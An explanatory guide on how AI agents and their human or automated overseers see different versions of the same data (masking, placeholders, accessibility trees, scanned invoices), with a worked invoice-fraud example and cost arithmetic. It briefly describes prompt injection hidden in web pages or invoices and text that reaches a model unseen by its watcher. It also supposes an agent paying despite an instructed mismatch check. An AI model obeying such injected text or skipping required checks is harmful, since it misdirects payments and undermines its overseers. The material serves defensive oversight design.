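# Overseeing AI agents that see different data from their reviewers

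## Why an AI agent and its overseer may be given different data

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions such as opening files, filling in forms, sending messages or paying bills. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent does this "with little to no human oversight", so companies that use agents have to supply the oversight themselves. For example, *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in Microsoft's accounting software that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the text, looks for the sender in the customer's list of vendors and drafts a purchase invoice. A member of staff must approve the draft before the software posts it to the accounts.

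An overseer is whoever judges the agent's actions or can stop them. A human overseer is called a reviewer, and an automated one, usually another model, is called a monitor. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people watch a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risk. It adds that people must understand that something needs correcting before they can intervene. That understanding depends on the data the overseer sees.

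The agent and the overseer often work from different data. The original is the data before anyone hid, replaced or reformatted any of it for the agent. The agent's view is the exact input the agent received when it chose an action, and the transform is the procedure that turns the original into that view. Reviewers usually read the original. Monitors may get the original, the agent's view, or less than the agent had. Whether an overseer can judge an action without seeing what the agent saw depends partly on what the overseer has to decide, and when.

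### Approval, review and grading

When an action needs approval, the agent stops beforehand, shows a reviewer what it proposes and continues only with consent. Microsoft requires this step before the Payables Agent adds a new vendor or turns a draft into a purchase invoice. People cannot approve every step of a long task, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Too many requests defeat the purpose of approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

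Reviewers work afterwards from a record of what the agent did. The Payables Agent leaves a timeline of its steps for them. OpenAI uses a model to do the first review of its internal coding agents' work, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). After a session ends, the model reads the agent's tool use and internal reasoning, then passes suspicious cases to people. Those people depend on the model's selection as well as on their own reading.

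In grading for training, a person or a model scores the agent's actions, and the developer uses the scores to adjust its future behaviour. A mistaken grade can therefore affect many later payments, rather than the single payment that a mistaken approval lets through. Gaube and colleagues count retraining as a way of intervening, alongside correcting a single output or halting a process. The same person may do all of this work. Mitchell and colleagues observe that today's human in the loop has to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and that the resulting interactions can also serve as training data.

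### Reasons for altering the data

**Privacy** is the most familiar reason. Many agents send instructions and screenshots containing names, addresses and account numbers to a model on somebody else's servers. In *PrivacyGuard*, Yuan and Li (2026) built software that intercepts this material on the user's own device. When a delivery task contains a full New York address, the device replaces it with a placeholder such as ADDR#2 before sending anything. A stored list, called the mapping table, links each placeholder to its real value. The remote model can plan with the placeholder or request ADDR#2.CITY, which the device fills in locally as "New York". Some kinds of placeholder carry more information than others. In a related design from Google, *Method for Secure AI Grounding using Semantic Token Substitution and Client-Side Re-Hydration*, the user's device restores the real values in the model's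 reply, so the person sees names that were hidden from the model.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has stopped masking data for its AI agents. Its masking feature replaces sensitive values in a prompt before an outside model receives it and restores them in the reply. In the example from Salesforce's *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking*, "Jim" becomes Person_0. Salesforce's *LLM Data Masking* reports that the company disabled masking for Agentforce, its agent product, because it added delay and hindered the agent's planning and actions. Many customers had also reported less accurate responses. An agent looking for accounts similar to a given one, for instance, needs the details of that account. Masking still works in features outside Agentforce, such as Service Replies. For agents, Salesforce relies instead on agreements that forbid the large model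 providers to retain customer data, on access controls, and on a plan to host some models inside its own secure network.

Salesforce gives no measurements and has a product to sell, but research on agents that operate phone screens supports its general complaint. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) warns that naive masking may severely harm usability, because the task often requires the private details that are masked. How much masking hurts performance depends on how well it is designed. Yuan and Li tested agents on Android tasks that required them to refer to a hidden value. With placeholders that recognised only exact repeats of a value, the agents completed 8 of 30 tasks in one test series and 7 of 30 in another. Yuan and Li's own placeholders, which connect different forms of the same address, raised these figures to 17 and 20, which still left at least a third of the tasks unfinished.

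**Security** is another reason to withhold data, because some of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, an email or the small print of an invoice, hoping the model will obey it. This is called prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to how agents handle results from tools, which flow back into the planning model as if they were authoritative, although they are the least trustworthy input it gets. One defence is to keep such text out of the agent's view. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does this on a small scale in its coding tool. When Claude controls a Mac, the user can still see the terminal window on the screen, but the software leaves it out of every screenshot so that prompts displayed there cannot feed back into the model. Some designs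 go much further and have the acting model work on content it never reads.

Fairness calls for hiding from the model any facts that should not count, such as an applicant's race or gender, because telling it to disregard them may not be enough. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested this with 65 yes-or-no decisions on matters such as loans and promotions. They varied the person's race and gender to produce 520 prompts, and compared each response with the model's response to the same case with those attributes removed. Including race and gender shifted the log odds of "yes" by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 for GPT-4.1, or factors of roughly 4 and 47 in the odds. When they asked the models to estimate what they would have decided without the information, the gap from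 the blind response grew to 5.46 and 9.24, even though some of the bias between groups shrank.

Sending a redacted version of the case to a fresh copy of the model solves the problem, since the copy has no access to the removed facts. Both models are old by late 2026, and the size of the effects may have changed, but this remedy doesn't rely on a model's ability to ignore information. The redaction must be careful, though. When GPT-4.1 redacted the cases itself under an instruction to ignore race and gender, it left gendered pronouns in a third of them.

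**Cost and format** explain many alterations that aren't meant to conceal anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, shrinks every screenshot before the model receives it. A screenshot from a 16-inch MacBook Pro goes from 3456 by 2234 pixels to about 1372 by 887, roughly a sixth of the pixels. Text that a person reads comfortably may then be too small for the model, so Anthropic advises users to enlarge it in the app. Shrinking the image can also cause the agent to click in the wrong place. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes how a model may choose a point on the reduced image while the program that performs the click expects coordinates at the original resolution.

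Playwright, a tool for controlling web browsers, gives the agent a text list instead of a picture of the page. Playwright's *Snapshots* documents the format with a to-do page, whose list includes a heading, a checkbox named "Toggle Todo" and a link named "Completed", each with a reference code that the agent uses to click on it. The list takes less processing than an image and identifies each element exactly. Playwright's documentation recommends adding a screenshot for charts and pages full of images, because the list does not convey what they look like. A reviewer who opens the same page in an ordinary browser sees the layout and pictures from the start.

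### One invoice in two versions

A company might use an agent to pay or hold invoices. The company tells the agent to pay an invoice if the amount matches the purchase order and the bank account matches the one on file for that vendor, and otherwise to hold it for a person. For privacy, the company replaces vendor names and account numbers with placeholders, so the agent sees VENDOR-1 and ACCOUNT-3 while the reviewer sees the real names and numbers.

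A fraudster sends a forged invoice in the name of Marsh Lane Printing, an imaginary supplier. The invoice has a new account number that happens to end in the same four digits as the real one. The transform compares only those four digits when it assigns placeholders.

| | Original, which the reviewer sees | Agent's view |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Marsh Lane Printing | VENDOR-1 |
| Amount on purchase order | $4,800 | $4,800 |
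| Amount on invoice | $4,800 | $4,800 |
| Account on file | 6120 4471 | ACCOUNT-3 |
| Account on invoice | 9385 4471 | ACCOUNT-3 |

Both checks succeed, so the agent orders payment to ACCOUNT-3. The payment software looks up ACCOUNT-3 in the mapping table, retrieves the number it stored most recently, which came from the forged invoice, and sends $4,800 to the fraudster.

The action was wrong given the facts, because the accounts differed and the company lost its money. But it was reasonable given what the agent saw, because the agent followed its instructions and nothing in its view distinguished one account from the other. A reviewer with the original can tell in seconds that the action was wrong, but could easily conclude that the agent had skipped a check, when the fault lay in the transform.

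The answers can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose the Marsh Lane invoice is genuine and shows the account number on file, but without a space, and the transform treats the two versions as different accounts. The agent now sees ACCOUNT-3 on file and ACCOUNT-4 on the invoice. If it pays anyway, the money reaches the right supplier, and the reviewer, who sees the same number in both places, finds nothing to correct. Yet the agent ignored an apparent mismatch that its instructions required it to act on, and it may do so again when the mismatch is real.

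Whether the payment was right determines whether the company must try to recover the money. Whether it was reasonable helps show whether to fix the agent or the transform. It also matters for grading, because a low score for the forged invoice would penalise the agent for missing a difference that its view did not contain. Gaps in the data do not always excuse an agent, however. If the instructions had included a warning that placeholders match on only four digits, or if the agent could have requested a full comparison, paying without one would have been careless. A fair judgement of reasonableness therefore considers the agent's instructions and tools as well as its data.

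Reviewers often lack that material. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) describes the difficulty in terms borrowed from economics. The principal, who delegates the task, does not directly observe what information the agent had or what it did with it. Even when a good record exists, the reviewer may not be able to open it. Microsoft stores the Payables Agent's full inputs and outputs for 20 days, but only Microsoft personnel can open them, as part of a customer's support request. The customer's reviewer relies on the timeline and the agent's explanations.

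Showing reviewers the agent's view may not be enough either, if they have already read the original. Christian and Mazor point to a long line of research on hindsight bias, in which people fail to estimate what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when researchers instruct or pay them to try. A reviewer who knows that 9385 4471 belongs to a fraudster will probably judge the agent's payment more harshly than it deserves.

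Monitors may have the same trouble. In one of Christian and Mazor's tests, models received the full case, then a redacted version, and were asked to consider only the redacted one. Their responses were further from the blind responses than when they were given only the full case (3.81 versus 1.34 for Qwen, and 7.25 versus 3.85 for GPT-4.1). Those decisions were about loans and promotions, which is a different task from judging another agent's payment, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a monitor with both versions of an invoice can ignore the original when asked.

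## Listing what each party sees and what gets lost

The forged invoice passed through a single transform. An agent in daily use usually gets its data through several in sequence, and its overseers may see the data at different points. Jones (2026), in *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*, points out that each time an agent has to interpret a page, there is another chance for error. A company can find many of these errors early by listing every step and what each party receives from it.

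### A table of views

The table below lists what each party sees and what gets lost at the company in the invoice example, with some invented detail. Software extracts the text of each invoice, swaps in the placeholders, fetches related records and shortens them to fit the model's input. A monitor reads the log after each session.

| Step | Agent | Reviewer | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Nothing directly | PDF invoice and covering email | Nothing directly |
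| Text extraction | Words and figures, without stamps or layout | Nothing | Nothing |
| Redaction | VENDOR-1, ACCOUNT-3 | Real name and number | VENDOR-1, ACCOUNT-3 |
| Retrieval | Purchase order and payments from the past 90 days | All accounts, if the reviewer searches | Titles of the records |
| Shortening | Ten latest payments | No change | No change |
| Model input | Instructions and the shortened, redacted text | Nothing | Instructions only |
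| Log | Its own earlier steps in the task | Timeline of steps | Every action, with the agent's reasoning |
| Approval screen | The answer, yes or no | Proposed payment and the agent's explanation | Nothing |

The agent's column shows what the agent could not have known. If the company paid an invoice four months ago and the supplier sends it again, the agent cannot recognise the duplicate because the earlier payment falls outside its 90 days of data. The row for model input shows that neither overseer receives the agent's view, so neither can determine what the agent knew.

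Design documents describe how the system was meant to work, so it is safer to build the table by sending a real invoice through, saving the output of every step, and opening the approval screen and the monitor's input as they appear in use. The table should also note who can open each record and for how long.

Shortening needs its own row because it can remove a lot. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) reports that pages in a standard collection of web tasks had 2,473 elements on average, while the median number of actions on a page during a task was six. In the paper's system, the model picks out the regions of a page that seem relevant and receives those in full, with only a short label for each of the others. This cut the length of the agent's view by 30% for GPT-5.1 and 52% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and both completed slightly more tasks overall. But a reviewer who sees the whole page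 can't tell which regions the agent saw in full, because the model chooses again on every new page. The agent can also ask for the full page, so the log needs to record whether it did.

### How two views can be related

Statisticians and economists have a precise way to compare what two parties know. The state, S, is the set of facts that matter to a decision, such as whether the company has already paid an invoice. The reviewer's view, H, and the agent's view, A, both depend on S, but either may omit parts of it or contain errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) uses this set-up to study an AI that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide.

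If software could compute A from H, perhaps adding random noise, then A is a garbling of H. When the views have a limited number of possible values, the definition in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a course text, amounts to the following equation:

P(A = a | S = s) = Σₕ g(a | h) × P(H = h | S = s)

The left side is the chance that the agent sees a when the true state is s. On the right, g is a fixed rule, independent of S, that gives the chance of each possible agent view given the reviewer's view. Replacing names with placeholders and blurring an image are both rules of this kind.

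The statistician David Blackwell proved that A is a garbling of H exactly when an ideal decision-maker can do at least as well with H as with A in every possible task (restated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, 2026). But real decision-makers may do worse with more data, as Christian and Mazor's models did when they failed to ignore race and gender.

When A is a garbling of H, the reviewer has at least as much information as the agent about whether a payment was right. To judge whether the payment was reasonable, the reviewer also has to find out what the transform produced. If the transform always gives the same output for the same input, the reviewer can run it again. If it involves chance, or a model's choice as in Kwon and Lee's system, the reviewer needs a saved copy of the agent's view.

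H can also be a garbling of A, as when the reviewer works only from an approval screen showing a vendor, an amount and a one-line explanation, all drawn from material the agent had in full. If the agent proposes holding a payment because the supplier has emailed about a change of bank, the reviewer can't check from the screen whether that email exists or what it says. A hold that looks overcautious may therefore be correct. In Garber and colleagues' model, which party has the fuller view also determines which can be given the decision. This result bears on when an agent should wait for approval.

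Often each party knows something the other doesn't, so neither view is a garbling of the other. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an AI helps a person delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code is for. Running code for 2.0 on version 1.0 crashes the computer, and neither party can predict the crash alone.

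In that situation, which view is better depends on the task. Suppose a company receives genuine, duplicate and forged invoices. One view shows only whether an invoice is a duplicate, and the other shows only whether it is forged, so the first is better for catching duplicates and the second for catching forgeries. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has the same structure, with three states and two tasks that favour different views. An overseer who sees more than the agent overall may therefore still lack the fact that justified a particular action.

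The equation itself creates a complication for overseers. Suppose a smudged digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and the reviewer reads it correctly 90% of the time and the agent 80%. The agent's view satisfies the equation because switching the reviewer's reading one time in eight would give 80% accuracy. If the agent's reading was actually produced that way, it adds nothing to the reviewer's.

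But suppose the agent read a separate scan and its errors are independent. The reviewer's reading is then about 97% likely to be right when the two agree and only about 69% likely when they differ, so the agent's view adds information even though it is less accurate. Garber and colleagues call a view redundant when A depends on S only through H, a stricter condition that rules out this case. An overseer needs this condition to hold before concluding that the agent's view adds nothing.

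### Merges and splits

The two Marsh Lane examples show opposite ways of losing information. The forged invoice caused a merge, in which two different originals look the same to the agent. When the space was missing from the genuine invoice, one original looked like two different things, which is a split.

Splits can also hide duplicates. Suppose Marsh Lane emails an invoice numbered INV-2207 and later posts a paper copy, which the company scans. The scanned text reads "INV 2207", without the hyphen, so the transform assigns INVOICE-7 to the first copy and INVOICE-12 to the second. The agent searches past payments for INVOICE-12, finds none and concludes that the invoice is new.

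For the case as a whole, this split has the same effect as a merge. The agent now sees the same thing for a duplicate invoice and a new one, a number with no earlier payment, although the duplicate should be held and the new one paid. The garbling equation therefore covers both kinds of loss. A merge calls for a finer comparison, while a split calls for a coarser one that ignores spaces and hyphens. Taking either remedy too far creates the opposite problem. For example, comparing only the last four digits of an account number fixes the missing space but lets the forgery through.

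A merge matters only when the agent's instructions call for different actions in the merged cases. If a supplier has two branches with the same bank account and the same payment rules, giving them one placeholder changes no decision. If the company later sets a separate spending limit for each branch, the same merge becomes a fault.

### What a hidden duplicate costs

Suppose 5% of incoming invoices are duplicates. Paying a duplicate costs $4,000, and holding a genuine invoice costs $100 in staff time and late fees. Paying a genuine invoice or holding a duplicate costs nothing extra. Anyone who sees the originals can hold the duplicates, pay the rest and lose nothing.

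Now suppose a split makes every duplicate look new. The agent cannot tell the invoices apart, so it has to choose between paying all of them and holding all of them:

- Paying all costs 5% × $4,000 = $200 per invoice on average.
- Holding all costs 95% × $100 = $95 per invoice on average.

The agent's best policy, given the data it sees, is to hold every invoice. This looks absurd to a reviewer with the originals, because 950 of the 1,000 invoices held were plainly fine. If the reviewer then tells the agent to pay whenever nothing looks wrong, the average cost per invoice rises from $95 to $200. Repairing the transform would reduce the cost to zero, so the repair is worth up to $95 per invoice. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* defines the value of an information source in the same way, as the best expected result with it minus the best expected result without it.

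The right policy also depends on how often the split occurs. Suppose the transform hides 40% of the duplicates, and the agent recognises and holds the rest. Hidden duplicates are then 2% of invoices, so paying everything that looks new costs 2% × $4,000 = $80 per invoice, which is less than the $95 for holding it all. The costs are equal when the transform hides 47.5% of duplicates, so the agent should pay invoices that look new when the share is lower and hold them when it is higher.

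A reviewer could read exactly what the agent read about an invoice and still misjudge the agent's decision. The text would be the same whether the transform hides 10% of duplicates or 90%, but paying would be sensible at 10% and reckless at 90%. To judge whether the agent acted reasonably, the reviewer also needs to know the transform's error rate and whether the agent was told it.

Additional data does not always improve the decision. With these costs, the agent should hold any invoice with more than about a 2.4% chance of being a duplicate. A new clue might lower the chance from 5% to 3% for some invoices and raise it to 8% for others. The agent would still hold every invoice, so restoring the clue to its view would save no money.

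### Web pages in three forms

On web pages, the agent and its reviewer often each see something the other doesn't. A browser turns code into a page for people to look at. It also builds an accessibility tree, a structured list of headings, links, buttons and form fields that screen readers use to describe the page to blind people. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes a website as an underlying state that the agent never observes directly, and a function that turns this state into code, a tree or a screenshot. A reviewer using an ordinary browser sees something close to the screenshot.

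The heading examples below come from *Examples of Included in the accessibility tree* by W3C, the body that sets web standards. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the hidden form field. The spreadsheet example comes from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) and represents services such as Google Sheets that draw their contents on a canvas, an area the page fills in like a picture.

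| Item on the page | Code | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heading | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heading positioned off screen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heading with a mark that removes it from the tree | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden form field | Yes | No | No |
| Spreadsheet cells on a canvas | No | No | Yes |

An agent that works from the tree may act on a heading that isn't visible on the screen and miss another that is. The hidden form field is missing from both the tree and the screenshot, yet the browser sends its contents when the agent submits the form. The agent and the reviewer could therefore agree about what the form contains and both be wrong. An attacker can also mislead an agent with text that reaches the model but not the person watching.

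Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, designed test pages around such differences to tell web agents apart by their behaviour. On a quiz page, the answer buttons' identifiers in the code did not match their visible text, so an agent choosing by identifier could click an answer that was right according to the code but looked wrong to anyone watching. On another page, a button appeared only when the mouse pointer was over a panel, but an agent reading the code might find it without moving the mouse. Even on ordinary pages, an agent using screenshots may have to scroll down to a button that an agent using the code or the tree can already use.

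Converting a page to text also merges things that people easily tell apart. In Iqbal's example, another company's advertisement and the site's own checkout button both become plain text. The browser's records only partly restore the distinction. Iqbal traced who had created or changed each element on 1,270 real pages and found that the browser's standard method wrongly attributed 58.7% of outside companies' elements to the site itself. A table of views for a web agent should therefore list who wrote each piece of content as well as what it contains.

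Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, reports from a year of operating it that the tree loses other information too. Some buttons have no label in the tree. Explanatory notes can appear at the end of the page's code with nothing to connect them to the field they explain. The tree may also fail to show that a dialog box covers other buttons, so the agent tries to click something behind it. But the tree can be much more compact than the code. One form field, "Total Weight (kg)", took more than 100 lines of code but only two entries in the tree.

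These losses are common on the public web. WebAIM (2025), a web accessibility organisation, scanned a million home pages and found images with no text description on 55.5% of them. It also found that 34.2% of all form inputs lacked a proper label, and that the average page had 18 marks that remove an element from the tree. Text was too faint against its background on 79.1% of pages, so a reviewer may overlook words that an agent reads easily. According to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*, the average number of detectable errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1 in the 2026 scan. These figures cover home pages, not supplier portals or accounting systems, so a company has to check the pages its own agent uses.

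Many agents now combine a page's code, tree and screenshot. In Google's guide *Build agent-friendly websites*, Kulikowski and More warn that relying on only one of these leaves a "semantic gap". The code may not make clear that a generic box works as a button, while a screenshot shows where the button is but not what it will do. Agents therefore take a list of elements from the code and tree and compare it with the screenshot. This reduces what the agent misses but gives the reviewer more to keep track of. If the tree and the screenshot conflict, the log must contain both for anyone to work out why the agent clicked where it did.

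### Text layers and page images

Documents have a similar problem. A PDF can hold a picture of each page and a separate layer of text that software can search and copy. When someone scans a paper invoice, the scanner produces the picture, and character-recognition software, which makes mistakes, produces the text layer. The reviewer reads the picture, while an extraction program may read only the text layer.

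Suppose the recognition software reads the account number on a genuine Marsh Lane invoice as 6120 4477 instead of 6120 4471. The agent finds that the number doesn't match the one on file and holds the invoice. The reviewer sees the correct number both on the invoice and on file, and can't see why the agent held it. The agent followed its instructions, but the misreading gave it a different number from the one the reviewer sees on the invoice.

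Either version may also contain things the other lacks. An employee might draw a black box over a bank account number but leave the number in the text layer, where the agent still receives it. A handwritten "cancelled" or a PAID stamp may be obvious in the page image but absent from the text. The company should therefore give the text layer and the page image separate rows in its table of views, even though the reviewer thinks of them as one file.

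### Checking for differences

A table of views contains only the differences somebody thought to look for. Comparing two independent extractions of the same original can reveal others. For an invoice, one program can read the text layer while another recognises the characters in the page image, and the company can compare their results for the vendor, amount, account and invoice number. If both programs read the text layer, they would both repeat its mistakes. For a website, the company can compare the tree with the screenshot.

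An example in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* helps show what a second extraction can achieve. Suppose a fact has two equally likely values, and two independent readings are each right 75% of the time. A system that must always choose a value is no more accurate with both readings than with one. But the readings agree in 62.5% of cases, and when they agree, they are right 90% of the time. The second reading therefore becomes useful if the system can send disagreements to a person. Agreement doesn't show that the data is complete, since both extractions could miss the same hidden field.

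A company can also run automated tests on its own web pages. Chrome for Developers' *A developer toolkit to make your website agent-ready* describes audits in Lighthouse, Google's page-testing tool, that check how well a page works for agents, including its accessibility.

Another check is to rebuild the original from the agent's view and the mapping table. This fails for the forged invoice because ACCOUNT-3 appears in both places. The table returns 9385 4471 for both, but the account on file should have been 6120 4471. The test has to take place inside the company, because if an outsider could rebuild the original from the view alone, the redaction would have failed.

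Rebuilding does not detect splits, though. On the genuine invoice, ACCOUNT-3 turns back into "6120 4471" and ACCOUNT-4 into "61204471". Both match the original, so the test passes even though the agent saw one account as two.

To find splits, staff have to label a sample of record pairs by whether both records refer to the same real thing, then compare the labels with the placeholders. They count a merge when records of different things share a placeholder, and a split when records of the same thing have different ones. Suppose staff identify 200 pairs of duplicate invoices, and in 30 of those pairs the transform has given the two invoices different placeholders. The split rate is 15%, well below the 47.5% at which the agent should start holding everything. At that rate, paying invoices that look new would cost an average of $30 each.

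Merges are harder to count, because most randomly chosen pairs are so different that no transform would make them look the same. The sample should include similar pairs, such as accounts with the same last four digits. It also needs to be large, because even if staff find no merges in 300 similar pairs, the true rate among such pairs could still be about 1%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many such pairs the agent encounters and how serious each mistake would be.

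The results can go out of date even if the company doesn't change its own software. Ishmam and Marino built six versions of the same websites in the styles of different periods, keeping the tasks and data fixed. The newer versions had more complicated code and trees, and sometimes pop-up advertisements, and agents that relied on screenshots were vulnerable to the changes. When a supplier redesigns its invoices or its website, the company needs to compare the extractions and count merges and splits again.

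## Choosing how to hide data from the agent

A company can compare ways of hiding the same data by counting merges and splits. One may let the agent check whether two account numbers match, while another makes them all look alike. The choice also affects what an overseer can assume the agent knows, because a capable model can sometimes work out what a placeholder stands for.

### One sentence altered six ways

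Suppose the forged invoice arrives with an email that reads "Marsh Lane Printing has moved its account from 6120 4471 to 9385 4471." The company could hide the name and numbers in any of these ways:

| Method | Agent's view | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | [REDACTED] has moved its account from [REDACTED] to [REDACTED] | Merges all hidden values |
| General category | [COMPANY] has moved its account from [ACCOUNT] to [ACCOUNT] | Merges all values of the same kind |
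| Numbered placeholder | VENDOR-1 has moved its account from ACCOUNT-3 to ACCOUNT-4 | Merges or splits values if the matching is poor |
| Partial masking | MXXXX LXXX PXXXXXXX has moved its account from XXXX 4471 to XXXX 4471 | Merges values whose visible parts agree |
| Random string | Qx82Lf has moved its account from Tn40Vz to Bw17Kd | Splits a value that appears in two spellings |
| Realistic substitute | Alder Court Supplies has moved its account from 7714 2036 to 2958 6640 | Splits values as random strings do, and adds false details |

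After redaction, the agent knows that somebody has changed accounts but can't tell which of the two accounts is on the invoice. Replacing the details with general categories causes the same problem. Partial masking removes the warning altogether, because the supplier seems to have moved to the account it already had.

Numbered placeholders and random strings both keep the accounts distinct, but some transforms restart the numbering with every document. VENDOR-1 may then be one company in Monday's email and another in Tuesday's (a merge), and a company that appears in both emails may get two numbers (a split). If the agent compares documents, the transform needs to use a single mapping table for all of them.

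Realistic substitutes keep the text natural and can hide the transform's mistakes, because an outsider can't easily tell a real name the transform missed from an invented one. But if "Supplies" replaces "Printing" in a company's name, it suggests a different trade, and the agent may act on that. A reviewer who reads "Alder Court Supplies" in the agent's explanation may also conclude that the agent made the company up.

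A crude method can suit a narrow task. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) replaced the company's name in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". This does little harm if the model only judges whether the news is good or bad for one company, but it would be useless for comparing two vendors. The replacement software also found nothing to replace in more than a fifth of the headlines in one collection.

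### What hiding costs

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, gave five models the same questions with and without names and other identifying details. To hide the details, they replaced each one with a numbered placeholder. After the model answered, software put the real values back so that the answers could be scored fairly. They used 6,210 samples from eleven benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers.

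How far scores fell depended heavily on the task. On RGB, a test in which the model must find answers in retrieved documents and ignore irrelevant ones, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32. The other four models lost between 0.22 and 0.44. On MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning over long texts, no model's score changed by more than 0.03, although these texts are also full of names. Deußer and colleagues suggest that placeholders make it harder to combine information from several sources. If so, they would hurt the performance of an agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and past payments more than that of one that summarises a single letter.

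Stronger models lost more on average when names were hidden. Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 percentage points, while Teuken-7B lost 2.3. Stronger models may rely more on specific names, but Teuken's scores also had less room to drop, since they were close to zero on two of the benchmarks even with the original names. Hiding names improved the scores of four of the five models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, perhaps because a familiar name can prompt a model to repeat something false.

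Deußer and colleagues then compared methods on GPT-4o mini. On MuSR, the model scored 0.73 with the originals, 0.70 with numbered placeholders, 0.58 with general categories and 0.52 with redaction. In the main experiment it also scored 0.70 with the originals, so numbered placeholders may not have lowered the score. Part of the loss from redaction comes from scoring, because software can't turn [REDACTED] back into the right name. An agent would have the same problem, since payment software can't look up [REDACTED] in a mapping table.

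Some of the errors came from hiding things that weren't private. In a question about eclipses, the transform replaced the Earth and the Sun with LOC-1 and LOC-2, and the model chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, the transform hid three of the four possible answers. A company that hides only vendor names and account numbers should therefore lose less accuracy than these scores suggest.

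Telling GPT-4o mini that its input was anonymised made no consistent difference. But the two notices in the experiment contained only a general warning that context might be missing. Neither explained that equal labels mean equal values, or that the numbers in the labels don't indicate order or size. A fuller explanation might help, though a company would have to test it.

An error about exchange rates illustrates the problem. In the original question, the euro cost $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and the model correctly answered that the euro had risen. In the altered version, the labels MONETARYVALUE-1 and MONETARYVALUE-2 replaced the prices. The model wrote that a euro now cost more dollars than the day before, but it could not have known this, because different labels show only that the prices differ. It then contradicted itself by concluding that the euro had fallen.

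The question was impossible to answer from the agent's view of the data, but to a reviewer with the original, this looks like a beginner's mistake on an easy question. The transform was at fault for removing the order of the two prices, and the model was also at fault for making up an order and then misreading it. A note that the second price was about 3% higher would have kept the information the question required without revealing either price.

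Hiding a detail can also change how a model interprets the remaining text. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people. This suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful management at a profitable technology company. Once FIRM.1 and NUMBER.1 replace the name and number, the two announcements are the same. Consistent labels don't prevent this, because the model needs to know what sort of company it is reading about.

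Wu and colleagues measured the effect by asking GPT-4o-mini to estimate, from transcripts of companies' calls with investors, how likely each company was to have its credit rating cut within a year. They chose calls from after the model's training data ended, so its estimates couldn't rely on memorized outcomes. Scores from the original transcripts predicted downgrades better than scores from the altered ones, which didn't significantly improve the predictions when added to the original scores.

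They describe the loss with an equation. If R is the model's score for the original text and A its score for the altered text, with both adjusted to the same scale, then:

A = ρR + u

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores, and u is the part of A that is uncorrelated with R. If R contains everything useful in A, then A explains ρ² times as much of the variation in outcomes as R does. For example, with a correlation of 0.8, using A instead of R loses 36% of R's explanatory power.

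In a further test, the model scored ten kinds of credit risk and quoted a passage to support each score. About 41% of the lost predictive power came from the model missing a reason or citing different evidence. The other 59% came from cases where it cited the same passage but judged the risk differently. A reviewer who checks an agent's quotations against the original may therefore find them all accurate and still be unable to see why the agent reached its conclusion.

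These models are all old by late 2026, and newer ones seem to work better with well-chosen replacements. *Say Something Else* (2026) compared methods across seven leading models. Replacing details with pseudonyms preserved 98.5% of the usefulness achieved without protection, while leaving the details out preserved 86.6%. Replacing them with general categories was no better than no protection for either usefulness or privacy.

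### One label for each entity

Agents that operate phones and computers see the same value in many forms. In Yuan and Li's delivery example, a later screen shows only "5th Ave." in one place and "Apt. 24B" in another. A system that matches only exact repeats would give the two fragments and the full address three different labels.

Yuan and Li's transform divides each address into parts, such as city, road and flat number. It reuses a label when a new fragment shares a part with a stored address and contradicts none of that address's other parts. They tested it on 7,800 variations of 240 addresses, including abbreviations, missing parts and scanning errors. Exact matching scored 0.04 and their transform 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how consistently the label stayed with the address.

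This helps explain why agents completed more than twice as many Android tasks with the new transform as with exact matching. Being able to request part of an address also helped. For each of two models, 18 of the 30 runs required only part of an address. Agents completed none of these runs with exact matching. With the new transform, they completed 6 using one model and 12 using the other.

However, looser matching can cause merges. If a user has two addresses on the same road, a fragment with only the road's name fits both, and the software chooses the one it used most recently. In 6,000 artificial test cases, this rule chose the right address 5,286 times and the wrong one 714 times. Creating a new label whenever several addresses fitted gave the right result only 4,236 times. For payments, a company may still prefer new labels, since an unnecessary hold usually does less harm than a payment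 to the wrong account.

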